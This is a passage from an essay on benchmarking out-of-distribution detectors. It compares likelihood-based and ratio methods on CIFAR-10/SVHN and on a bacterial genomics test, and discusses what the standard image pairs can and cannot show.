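The background ratio is the best method in both tests, but its almost perfect detection on the images does not carry over to the bacteria, where its AUROC is only 0.755. Likelihood does better on the bacteria, where it is weak, than on the images, where it is badly inverted.

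Across the eleven kinds of method that Ren and colleagues tried (counting each once, with its best settings or largest ensemble), the rank correlation between the image pair and the other test is about 0.5, where 1 means the same order and about 0 means no relation. Leaving out the Mahalanobis distance, which drops from second place to last, raises the correlation to about 0.85. The image pair therefore predicted the order of most methods fairly well but was completely wrong about the Mahalanobis distance, and nothing in the image results would have revealed this exception.

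Suppose a laboratory examines 10,000 sequences, and 7,000 of them come from unknown bacteria, in line with estimates cited by Ren and colleagues. If OOD is the positive class, then at the FPR80 of the likelihood ratio, the best method, a threshold that flags 5,600 unknown sequences also flags 1,422 known ones. The filter then passes 1,578 known and 1,400 unknown sequences, so the classifier has no correct label for 47% of the sequences it receives. If ID is the positive class, the filter passes 2,400 known and 3,318 unknown sequences, which raises that share to 58%. Both shares are lower than the 70% without a filter, but a doctor still could not trust the classifier's answer for a single sequence.

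The laboratory may be able to do better than this if it can tell which fragments come from the same organism, because averaging their scores should separate the groups more clearly. But it also faces inputs that the test leaves out, such as the contaminating DNA from humans, plants and fungi that Ren and colleagues mention.

The bacterial results also show that likelihood can fail on data other than images. GC-content confounded the likelihood there, but the background ratio was roughly independent of it. A practitioner with a new kind of data should therefore check how closely the likelihood follows similarly simple properties, such as the length of a text or the loudness of a recording.

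### Are the usual pairs worth keeping?

The usual dataset pairs are worth using mainly because they have already exposed detectors that looked sound in theory. Researchers had reason to expect likelihood to work, but it failed on CIFAR-10/SVHN. The background ratio works on the same pair with PixelCNN++ but fails with a VAE. The test is quick and uses public data, so anyone can run it. If a detector can't tell house numbers from animals, the failure needs an explanation before anyone relies on the detector.

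A detector that fails on one dataset pair may still be useful elsewhere. The classifier for perturbed inputs in the table above did worse than guessing on Fashion-MNIST/MNIST but matched the highest class probability on the bacteria dataset. The pairs are most convincing as a minimum requirement when the detector's intended inputs are also images.

Critics can reply that these pairs are too easy to pass and test the wrong ability. A rule that flags the images to which the simple hierarchical VAE of Havtorn and colleagues assigns the *highest* likelihood has an AUROC of 0.917 on CIFAR-10/SVHN. That is higher than the hierarchical ratio with the same model (0.811), the ratio with BIVA (0.891) or the likelihood regret of Xiao and colleagues (0.875). On SVHN/CIFAR-10, the rule would get 0.008. Testing only in the usual direction can't distinguish a detector of unfamiliar content from a detector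 of simple pictures, and would rank the detector of simple pictures higher.

Ren and colleagues call image benchmarks important and use two of them, but also say the field needs more realistic datasets. Harder image tests address part of this criticism without requiring a new application. Withholding classes from training or pairing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 keeps the style of the images similar, so a detector that only picks out simple pictures should have little advantage on them. These tests still leave out faults such as a blurred lens or a wrongly set scanner, which change an image's low-level statistics while its content stays familiar.
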